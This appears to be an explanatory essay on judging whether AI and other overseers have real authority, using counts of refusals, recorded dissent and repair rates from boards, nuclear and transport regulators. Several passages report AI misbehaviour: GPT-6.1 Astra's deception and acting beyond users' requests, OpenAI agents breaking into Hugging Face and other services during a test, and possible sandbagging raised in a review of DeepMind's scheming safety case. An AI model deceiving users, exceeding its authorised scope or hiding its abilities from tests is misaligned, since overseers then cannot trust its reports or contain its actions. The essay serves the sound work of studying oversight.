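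In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thought the important thing was for developers to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions. He also thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it, which suggests that staff may have had some informal influence.

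Freedman had doubts about how long such efforts would last, given commercial pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment from inside a company. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had required the delay. Its main competitor, Anthropic, had said on 14 August that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If Anthropic was right about its own models, the absence of a pause there would not be evidence of weaker oversight, even though a count of pauses would show one at OpenAI and none at Anthropic.

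### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

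This is closer to a refusal than the August slowdown was. OpenAI permanently dropped the version, which it had intended to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It kept the underlying model, which it said it would use for later versions while it worked on the faults. It introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers did not wait very long for something newer.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described some of the business costs of OpenAI's decision to cancel the release. The news came out the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors also seemed to react badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson cited their reaction to counter the suspicion that OpenAI had cancelled the release for publicity, since the company would have known that investors might not like it. The argument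 is reasonable, although companies do misjudge publicity.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was making it itself. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models, and had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Its competitors had strong incentives to take advantage of any delay and might be less careful. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release. One reader commented that only the company that created the model could decide not to release it.

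The cancellation is good evidence that test results can stop a major product at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about any particular overseer's authority. Jain is an executive, and her department may have blocked the launch, or she may have been explaining a decision others had made. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune published in 2025 that his panel's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which would surely include a deceptive model. But Jackson's account does not mention the committee and describes the decision only as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part.

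There are at least three possibilities. The committee may have refused the launch, it may have warned managers that it would refuse, or managers may have cancelled the launch before the committee considered it. The first two would count as denials in the surveillance court's statistics. An early cancellation could still reflect the committee's influence, if managers expected it to object, or it could be unrelated to the committee.

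### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

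Delaying training has an advantage over delaying release, because a model that does not exist yet cannot escape or be stolen. But such a delay is harder to evaluate. Unlike both versions of Astra, this model had no test results, so outsiders cannot check whether the reasons for waiting were strong. They must also rely on the company's word for when training would otherwise have started.

The delay may have had little effect on the wider danger. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gave up. Six weeks without a pretraining run could still be expensive for the company, and accepting that expense would be some evidence of how seriously it takes its own safety concerns.

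Amodei announced this decision, and as far as the public knows, he made it as chief executive. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have recommended it and the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust may have supported it, or it may have been Amodei's own idea. It is welcome when an executive slows down voluntarily, but an overseer's authority matters most when the executive does not want to slow down.

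### Rules for counting

Most of the confusion about the surveillance court would disappear if everyone started from the same version of an application. For any oversight body, the natural starting point is the first version its members or staff see, even if that is an informal draft. The body should keep that version so that someone can later compare it with the one that went ahead.

Suppose a committee reviews 20 proposals. It approves 12 unchanged, approves five after changes, and refuses one. The company withdraws the other two after the committee warns it about them. If we count from the first version of each proposal and treat the withdrawals as refusals, the refusal rate is 15 percent (three in 20) and the modification rate is 25 percent (five in 20). Someone who counted only the 18 final proposals would find a refusal rate under 6 percent and no modifications.

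The count of refusals should therefore include proposals withdrawn after a warning, as the courts' statistics do. Proposals that the company drops before the overseer sees them belong on a separate list, since the company may have dropped them for reasons other than anticipating the overseer's response. A refused proposal that passes after changes should count as one modification, with the length of the delay recorded. By these rules, the August decision on Astra was a modification and a delay, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a refusal if an overseer caused it.

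Whoever does the counting also needs to define a substantive change in writing before looking at the cases. For a safety body, a workable definition is a change in what the company will do, who gets access, which safeguards apply or when the work may start. Corrections of wording should not count. Extra information is worth counting separately because it shows that the reviewers asked questions but may not have changed the decision. Separate counts would also make Walton's figure and the later court statistics easier to compare.

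Even with good definitions, a rate is of little use for a body that makes four decisions a year. An overseer that refuses one proposal in five, on average, has a 41 percent chance of refusing none in a given year. For one that refuses one in 20, the chance is 81 percent. A year without refusals is therefore unsurprising for either, and the second has a 36 percent chance of refusing nothing in five years. Small bodies should publish a list of cases, with the importance of each, rather than percentages, which are better suited to bodies that decide many cases, such as courts and patent offices.

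The hardest thing to establish is who initiated a change. Walton admitted that this could be a matter of judgement even for a judge who had seen the exchanges. The best evidence that the overseer initiated it is a dated objection the overseer wrote before the company changed its plan, especially if managers argued against the objection. If the company's own staff found the problem and its managers acted at once, that suggests the company is careful but doesn't test the overseer's authority. Where several people raised the same concern, the record should credit all of them, not just the most senior.

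Based on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, all three decisions of 2026 would have to be recorded as "initiator unknown". The companies could change that by adding a sentence to each announcement saying whether the responsible committee or officer had objected, and when.

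## Recorded dissent, minutes and resignations

A dated objection from an overseer is good evidence of who caused a change, but many objections change nothing. Frequent written dissent may mean that members of an oversight body argue freely with managers who listen, or that they write things down because nobody listens. It helps to know how often people dissent in ordinary organisations and what usually happens afterwards.

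### How often directors oppose management

Company boards normally keep their minutes private. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses complete minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings over a year at each company, and they record what each person said. For each of the 2,459 agenda items, Schwartz-Ziv noted whether directors sided with the chief executive, asked for more information or changed the proposal.

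Directors rarely voted against management. They rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9 percent of decisions and partly in another 1.5 percent. Only 3.3 percent of votes were not unanimous. Management almost never gave directors more than one option. But they asked for further information on 8 percent of matters, and on another 8 percent they took some initiative, such as revising the terms of a lease. In 63 percent of meetings, directors requested information, took an initiative or voted against the chief executive at least once.

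These figures suggest that a small safety committee that makes four decisions a year and opposes management 2.5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of going five years without opposing it. If the committee holds four meetings a year like those in Israel, the chance of a year without any request, initiative or contrary vote is about 2 percent. The Israeli meetings covered about six matters each, so a committee that discusses one product at a time would have fewer occasions to speak up. Even so, a lack of questions is a much earlier warning sign than a lack of opposing votes.

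A board can also vote for a proposal because it has backed down. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too large. One board made its chief executive write a new one. The other approved the original budget after the chief executive said that the board's intervention was close to a vote of no confidence in him. Someone who counted the votes without reading the discussion would conclude that the second board was satisfied with the budget.

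Government ministers appointed these directors, so boards elsewhere may behave differently. However, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that earlier interviews with directors of large listed companies showed a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive. Even complete minutes leave out what people settle before the meeting.

### What happens after a director dissents

Since 2004, companies listed in China have had to publish any dissenting votes by their independent directors, with names and reasons. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) compares directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals cannot explain its results.

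Dissent was even rarer than in Israel. Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They estimated that such dissent occurred in about 0.6 percent of board meetings. Usually only one director dissented, and 92 percent of the disputed proposals passed.

In the weeks around the announcement, the companies' shares fell by 2 to 2.6 percent relative to the market. Banks lent the companies less afterwards, and the securities regulator almost always investigated. Some of these companies were probably in trouble already, and directors may have dissented because they expected an investigation. Still, these reactions suggest that a director who loses the vote can influence a company by alerting people who have power over it. A member of a safety committee has no such influence if her objection stays in private minutes.

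Dissenters were less likely to keep their seats. About 10.7 percent left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1 percent of their colleagues, and companies reappointed 45 percent of dissenters and 56 percent of the others. Chinese directors can serve only two terms, and those in their first term, who could still be reappointed, were less likely to dissent. Lawyers dissented the most and chief executives of other companies the least. Readers of an oversight body's minutes should therefore find out who its members are and who decides whether they keep their seats.

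The evidence is mixed on whether dissent benefits directors in the long run. Jiang and colleagues found that in the three years after dissenting, directors gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than their colleagues. But *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships, perhaps because companies preferred lax directors.

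Directors may also dissent to protect themselves. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after the regulator penalised someone in their network of fellow directors for negligence. A self-protective objection can still be correct, but a member who mainly wants protection has little reason to keep pressing once the minutes record her objection. Follow-up questions at later meetings are therefore stronger evidence that a member wants to stop the proposal than a single objection is.

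### The US nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had a formal procedure for internal dissent for decades. Staff who disagree with a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion" against it. The NRC (2023) directive on these opinions expects people to talk to their supervisors first, and then sets out four main steps:

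1. An employee or contractor submits the opinion on a form. A programme manager checks that it qualifies and may try to arrange an informal settlement within 10 business days.
2. A panel of NRC experts who are independent of the issue reviews it and writes a report with recommendations.
3. The head of an office or region, or a deputy, reads the report, makes the decision and gives the dissenter the reasons.
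4. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

The panel gives the dissenter a hearing from people who had no part in the original decision, but a senior manager can still disagree with the panel. A dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona illustrates this. An emergency diesel generator exploded during a test, and the reactor's licence allowed it to run for only 10 days without that generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and some of its staff filed differing professional opinions.

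Lochbaum (2017), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, described the case in *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong*. The panel supported points that the dissenters had made, but the title suggests that he thought this had helped them little. The procedure was also too slow for such a dispute. Even under the NRC's later goal of 135 business days, a decision would have come long after the 62 days were over.

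It is unclear how often the procedure changes a decision. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a report for the NRC, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and compared them with the agency's tracking data. The data confirmed that cases took too long but could not be used to test the other concerns. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured their dissent procedures only through staff surveys.

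The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. That purpose is reasonable, but a procedure could fully achieve it without having any influence on decisions.

The number of filings is also inconclusive. Harrison concluded that it does not measure effectiveness because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* lists one differing professional opinion in 2015 and 11 in 2017. Staff may have come to trust the procedure more, or the agency may have made worse decisions. A few determined people can also change a small total.

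### Fear of retaliation

In one survey of people who had used the NRC's dissent procedures, three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). About 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision.

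Few people had filed objections, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. According to a later study by the NRC's enforcement office, released with the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the inspector general confirmed in 2010 that several people had received lower ratings just after filing a non-concurrence. The inspector general could not establish that the filing was the cause. The enforcement office found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years. This could mean that retaliation was rare, or that people who feared it were also afraid to report it.

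Staff as a whole were more positive. In 2015, 77 percent thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, up from 45 percent in 1998. About 62 percent were willing to use one of the formal procedures. Another 15 percent were not, and 82 percent of those cited fear of negative consequences as a reason. So roughly one employee in eight was willing to say in a survey that fear was a reason not to file. Formal dissents evidently undercount disagreement even at an agency that encourages them, and an anonymous survey is an easy way to find out by how much.

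Other dissent procedures have the same problem. US diplomats can send policy objections to senior officials through the State Department's Dissent Channel. According to *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, they have typically used it only five to 10 times a year, and many fear retaliation even though department policy prohibits it. The department's inspector general confirmed that the ambassador to Ireland retaliated in 1994 against two subordinates who had used the channel. She was reprimanded but kept her job. That outcome probably influenced colleagues who heard about the case more than the written policy did.

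### Faster answers to dissent

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC overhauled its procedures for handling staff dissent in March 2026. The agency now aims to resolve differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, and non-concurrences in 11 to 15 instead of 59. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance for safety, and staff assigned to a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish.

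Mike King, the NRC's top staff official, said that many of the disputes had little to do with safety and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an outside reform group, had proposed similar changes, recommending that the NRC match its response to the safety significance of the issue and add ways to settle disputes without escalation.

A quick answer can help the dissenter, since an objection to a draft is most useful before the draft becomes policy. The screening tool is more worrying because experts often disagree about how dangerous something is, and the agency would then have to take a position on the dispute to decide how much effort to put into it. The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences and took an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are far too few to tell whether the answers were any good.

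That same month, the commissioners decided a case in which staff had recorded a dissent. NRC staff had proposed changing the criteria for deciding whether an inspection finding is more than minor, and someone filed a non-concurrence. The staff reported it in their paper to the commissioners and summarised how they had evaluated the recommended changes. The commissioners approved the new criteria on 25 March, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The objection did not stop the change, but it reached the people with the final say before they decided. By contrast, during Columbia's last flight, Rodney Rocha at NASA wrote his objection in an e-mail but did not send it.

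### Axon's ethics board

Outside advisers have less to lose than employees, because the organisation they advise is rarely their main source of income. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of such advisers in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers, and members voted eight to four against it. That May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The company then announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, a much broader plan than the trial the board had opposed. Within days, nine of the 12 members resigned and Axon paused the project.

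The board's vote did not bind the company. The effect of the resignations is less clear, because many other people criticised the plan at the same time and Axon might have paused it anyway. The resignations made the disagreement highly visible, but they also removed the members who had been most willing to oppose the company. The pause also left managers free to resume the project later.

The board's influence also varied with the product. Anyone who assessed the board after the decision on face recognition would have concluded that Axon listened to its advisers, and that may have been true when following their advice meant giving up little. Three years later, the board could not stop the chief executive from announcing a product he strongly wanted and believed could save lives.

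### The West Midlands data ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has consulted a data ethics committee since 2019. Its members come from outside the force and advise on proposed data and AI tools. The committee has no veto, but it publishes its minutes and advice, which few comparable bodies do.

In 2020 the committee considered a system for predicting who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. A coding error had made the system look much more accurate than it was. The committee unanimously declined to support it, and the police did not put it into operation. This is consistent with the committee having real influence, but the developers had already found the error themselves, and a tool that worked so badly might have failed without any ethical review.

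When minutes are published, an outsider can see what the committee asked for, check whether the proposal came back with changes, and compare the dates. If a tool never comes back, the minutes don't show whether the force dropped it or why. To fill that gap, the police would have to publish a short response to each piece of advice, and later a note on what they did.

### How to interpret a pattern of dissent

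A small body, even a good one, will normally go several years without a dissent. The lack of dissent becomes suspicious if members also ask no questions and request no changes, or if they say in an anonymous survey that they have doubts they would not put in writing. It is more suspicious when managers choose the members and decide whether to reappoint them.

When members do dissent, the reply is more informative than the objection. A useful reply addresses the dissenter's argument and either announces a change or explains why there won't be one. Former diplomats told POGO that some replies to Dissent Channel messages merely restated existing policy. An official could write that kind of reply without reading the message, and outsiders can check whether the same is true of any other reply.

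A body can have real authority even though managers sometimes overrule it. Written reasons make overruling riskier for managers, because a manager who signs them is easier to blame if the dissenter turns out to be right. According to Harrison, the Food and Drug Administration requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to explain why in a memo. Outsiders can later compare such reasons with what happened. They can also look at the whole series of cases. If managers overrule every serious objection and never modify their plans, the body has little authority beyond the right to be heard.

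Members who resign in protest usually think they can no longer change the decision from inside, so a wave of resignations over an ignored objection is evidence that the body lacked authority at that time. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, as Axon's board shows. One resignation is much weaker evidence than nine, since people also leave because of new jobs, fatigue or personal quarrels.

The official explanation for a departure may not reveal the real reason. Four of the 11 Israeli companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year the minutes cover. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that in at least two cases the board forced the chief executive out, but the departure could have looked voluntary to outsiders. In one case, the public announcement only thanked the chief executive and said he had accepted a new position. A similar announcement could conceal that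 an overseer resigned in protest, particularly if she has agreed to keep the reason confidential.

The organisation's response to a resignation is easier to observe. The resignation may have strengthened the body if the organisation answers the objection publicly, changes the plan and appoints equally independent successors. The body will probably have less authority if the new members depend on management and the objections stop, even though the minutes will record less disagreement.

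## Whether findings lead to repairs

An organisation can answer an objection in detail without fixing the problem, so repairs are a better sign of an overseer's influence than replies. Measuring repairs requires deciding what counts as one, how long to wait for it and who can close the case. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been making these decisions for more than half a century.

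### How the NTSB classifies responses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on American railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It sends safety recommendations to the organisations best able to act on them, such as regulators, manufacturers and airlines. It has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. The board has to rely on persuasion and publicity because it cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations, as Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has noted.

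Staff assess each reply, and the board's members approve a status for the recommendation. The public can look up the status and the letters from both sides in a database. The categories below are condensed from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response or response received | The recipient has not replied, or the board has not yet judged the reply |
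| Open, acceptable | The recipient plans a change that would meet the recommendation or its aim |
| Open, unacceptable | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to think again |
| Closed, acceptable | The recipient has completed the change, a suitable alternative or something better |
| Closed, unacceptable | The recipient refused and further discussion seems pointless, or it never replied or took too long |
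| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that it was wrong, or had already complied |
| Closed, superseded or no longer applicable | A newer recommendation replaced this one, or events overtook it |

The board decides whether to close a recommendation, so a recipient can't close one by announcing that it has fixed the problem. The "reconsidered" category also stops the board from taking credit for changes that recipients had already made.

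The acceptance rate may understate the board's influence, because organisations sometimes make changes during an investigation, and the rate excludes any change made before a formal recommendation. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 356 "safety actions" that year. In one case, investigators could not establish why a Boston streetcar driver had passed a red signal, because the vehicle had no cameras. They pressed the transit agency about this, and it began installing cameras on all its streetcars.

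### One set of recommendations, several rates

The NTSB's traditional acceptance rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent from 1988 to 2008, according to its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*. In 2025, according to its annual report, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptable share of 90 percent. Its website lists 67 and nine for the same year, a similar share of 88 percent.

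The older series is so steady that it probably covers all recommendations since 1967. A cumulative rate like this changes little when recent results are poor. If 82 percent of 10,000 past recommendations had succeeded, and only half of the next 300 did, the overall rate would still be 81 percent.

Following one group of recommendations from the start is more informative. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, looked at all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, the board had closed 80 as acceptable, 29 as unacceptable and nine for other reasons. Another 69 were still open, and the board was satisfied with the recipients' plans for 55 of them. The acceptable closures were 43% of all the recommendations and 68% of those closed.

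| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for any reason | 118 of 187 | 63% |
| Acceptable, among those closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 80 of 109 | 73% |
| Completed or acceptably planned, among all issued | 135 of 187 | 72% |
| Completed acceptably, among all issued | 80 of 187 | 43% |

The last rate comes closest to measuring repairs, and it is by far the lowest. The first is the least useful, because in a quarter of the closed files the board had either given up on the recipient or replaced the recommendation after another accident or incident.

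Repairs also took a long time. About a third of the closed recommendations took up to 2.6 years, another third took 2.6 to 4.8 years, and the rest took up to 7.8 years. These figures leave out the 69 still open, all more than five years old. If we include them, the board had closed only 42 percent of all recommendations within 4.8 years.

The board may close its file on a recommendation well after the repair is made. In 2018 it urgently asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release. The FAA did so three days later, and the board closed the file after 129 days. Anyone measuring how fast an organisation responds should record both the repair date and the closing date.

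### The accountability office's fixed deadline

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented after a fixed period, so every recommendation gets the same amount of time. GAO lengthened that period from four years to five in its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations issued five years earlier, according to Legis1. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* puts the usual figure at more than 70 percent.

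An agency can't improve its success rate by leaving difficult recommendations open, because any still open after the fixed deadline count as failures. But extending the deadline from four years to five makes comparisons with earlier reports unreliable. The extra year can add successes and is unlikely to remove any, so the rate could rise even if agencies do nothing differently.

On the same five-year basis, the NTSB's rate for Roggow's aviation recommendations would be at most 43 percent. This doesn't prove that the NTSB has less influence than GAO, because an overseer that asks for little can expect a high rate. Many NTSB recommendations require the FAA to write new regulations for a whole industry, while GAO often asks an agency to improve its own management.

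Averages also hide differences between recipients. In 1990, GAO recommended that NASA fund its safety offices centrally. NASA had still not done so 13 years later, so the recommendation would have counted as unimplemented at either deadline. In August 2026, Legis1 reported that NASA had made no progress in a year on four recommendations that GAO considered priorities.

The NTSB has a similar backlog, which its annual closure figures leave out. At the end of 2025, 197 of its recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response, including 62 to the road safety regulator, 60 to the FAA and 38 to the railway regulator. During the year, it closed 36 recommendations to the same agencies as acceptable and seven as unacceptable. A journalism centre calculated that the railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, as Trains.com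 reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

The most serious findings may be among the slowest to lead to repairs. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The transport secretary acted immediately on the urgent recommendations the NTSB made that March. The board's final report in January 2026 made 50 more. Six months later, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the serious gaps were no closer to being addressed.

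### Closed files and remaining hazards

Even when a recommendation is closed as acceptable, the hazard may remain. In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. Part of the mechanism that controlled the tail had unscrewed in flight because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB closed three recommendations to the manufacturer in April 2026, after the manufacturer had revised its maintenance manual and sent a notice to operators.

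Under the revised manual, mechanics must replace the ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, so they no longer have to judge whether an old ring is good enough. This removes an opportunity for error if they follow the manual. The notice warned operators about unapproved seals that could make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly. It may have worked well, but sending it does not show how many seals operators found and removed.

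Repairs made after a single accident can differ greatly in strength, so counting completed actions doesn't show how effective they are. In May 2025 a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the bumping post. The transit agency reminded employees to stay focused, put up larger stop signs and cut the approach speed from 15 to 5 miles per hour. It also installed devices that apply the emergency brakes if a train goes too far. Unlike the reminder, which depends on drivers remembering it, these devices work even if a driver has fallen asleep.

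Safety audits inside companies seem to lead mostly to the weaker kind of repair. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), the safety researchers Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae found that corrective actions from such audits mostly dealt with shortcomings in paperwork and seldom with serious hazards, so the audits did more to reassure than to fix problems. Hospital investigators similarly tend to settle for reminders when the underlying fault is badly designed equipment.

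Auditors who mainly examine documents will mainly find faults in documents, as Michael Power's account of auditing would predict. Fixing those faults is sometimes the right repair, since a wrong instruction can kill someone. But a company audited this way could close every finding on time without making its machinery any safer.

If an overseer's funders judge it by the share of its recommendations that are closed, it may have a reason to recommend things that managers already intend to do, or to accept a new policy document when it had wanted a new machine.

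### A severity-weighted measure

A better measure would take account of how serious each finding was, what kind of change the organisation made and whether the problem came back. One way to do this is to give each finding three numbers:

- *s*, its severity: 1 for a minor finding, 5 for a serious one and 25 for one that could cause a disaster.
- *c*, the kind of change: 1 if it removes the hazard or blocks it automatically, 0.5 if it depends on people following a new procedure, and 0 if it alters only the records or if nothing has changed by the deadline. Correcting a document scores 1 if the document itself was the hazard.
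- *v*, verification: 1 if a later test finds that the problem has gone, 0.5 if nobody has tested, and 0 if the problem has returned.

The remediation score is the sum of *s* × *c* × *v* for all findings, divided by the sum of *s*. It is 100 percent if the organisation has fully repaired everything and someone has checked the repairs.

Suppose two companies each receive seven minor findings, two serious ones and one that could lead to a disaster. Company A fully fixes the minor problems, writes new procedures for the serious ones and leaves the worst one open. Company B uses technical barriers to fix the worst problem and one of the serious ones, and does nothing about the rest. Testers then check every repair and find that one of Company A's two serious problems has returned.

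| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings closed | 90% | 20% |
| Share closed, weighted by severity | 40% | 71% |
| Also weighted by kind of change | 29% | 71% |
| Also weighted by verification | 23% | 71% |

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the three levels of severity counted 1, 2 and 4 instead of 1, 5 and 25, company A would score 53 percent and company B only 40 percent. The overseer should therefore fix the weights before it knows the findings, and rate each finding's severity before the company replies. With only a dozen findings, it would do better to publish the whole list so that readers can apply their own weights.

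A few years without an accident are weak evidence that a fault has been repaired. If a fault causes an accident once in 20 years on average, there is an 86 percent chance of three quiet years even if nobody has fixed it. Someone has to test for the fault directly, and again later, because repairs can lapse. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, periodically surveys recipients of its major closed recommendations to check whether they are still following them, according to CSB's *Recommendation Statuses*.

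### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Oversight of AI has produced few public findings that anyone could track through to repairs. One set concerns Google DeepMind, which published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

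DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm while the company used it internally only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind tested the model on tasks designed to measure these abilities and concluded that it was not capable enough to cause such harm.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument as outside reviewers. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and found a good deal missing:

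- a definition of "severe harm"
- a description of the system, including which tools the model could use
- the meaning of "internal deployment", which could cover one laboratory or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- a systematic analysis of what could go wrong and how much risk remained
- proof that the model had not deliberately done badly on the tests
- a clear statement of whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model

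Barrett and colleagues also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, and that a deliberate saboteur has to get past people who are looking for sabotage. But an AI model with the right access could also cause an accident, and DeepMind's broadest claim covered any severe harm.

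The reviewers rated the test results as moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak evidence that it would lack them in real use. They judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of the gaps would matter much less in a research paper.

DeepMind's involvement in the review was limited. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified its main claim before the review began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. This cooperation did not amount to a repair. In the NTSB's terms, each finding would remain open until DeepMind had made a change or explained why it disagreed, and the reviewers had judged its response.

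The findings also differ in how hard they are to fix. DeepMind could define "severe harm" in an afternoon, which would make the document clearer but not make the model safer. Showing that a model has not hidden its abilities would require new experiments and might be impossible with current methods. If DeepMind fixed only the five easiest items, it could report that it had addressed most of the reviewers' concerns.

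### OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has described its repairs in much more detail, following a far more serious finding. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a July 2026 cybersecurity test also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

One cause was that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses of its models it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run and test in which models could use tools. It later tested the safeguards it uses on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own research.

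Right after the incident, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It resumed each kind of work once it judged that work safe. The two-week training pause gave it time for longer-lasting changes, which it described in August and September.

| Change | How it works | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
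| Stricter isolation | Barriers separate model-written code from the internet and other networks, so that one breach should not be enough to get out | Hire independent testers to attack the barriers |
| Wider monitoring | Automated systems examine all training and tests with tools for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Plant suspicious behaviour and time the response |
| A blocking alignment check | A model has to pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it | Read dated results, including any failures |
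| More alignment training | Training discourages models from ignoring restrictions or cheating on tasks | Test the released model |

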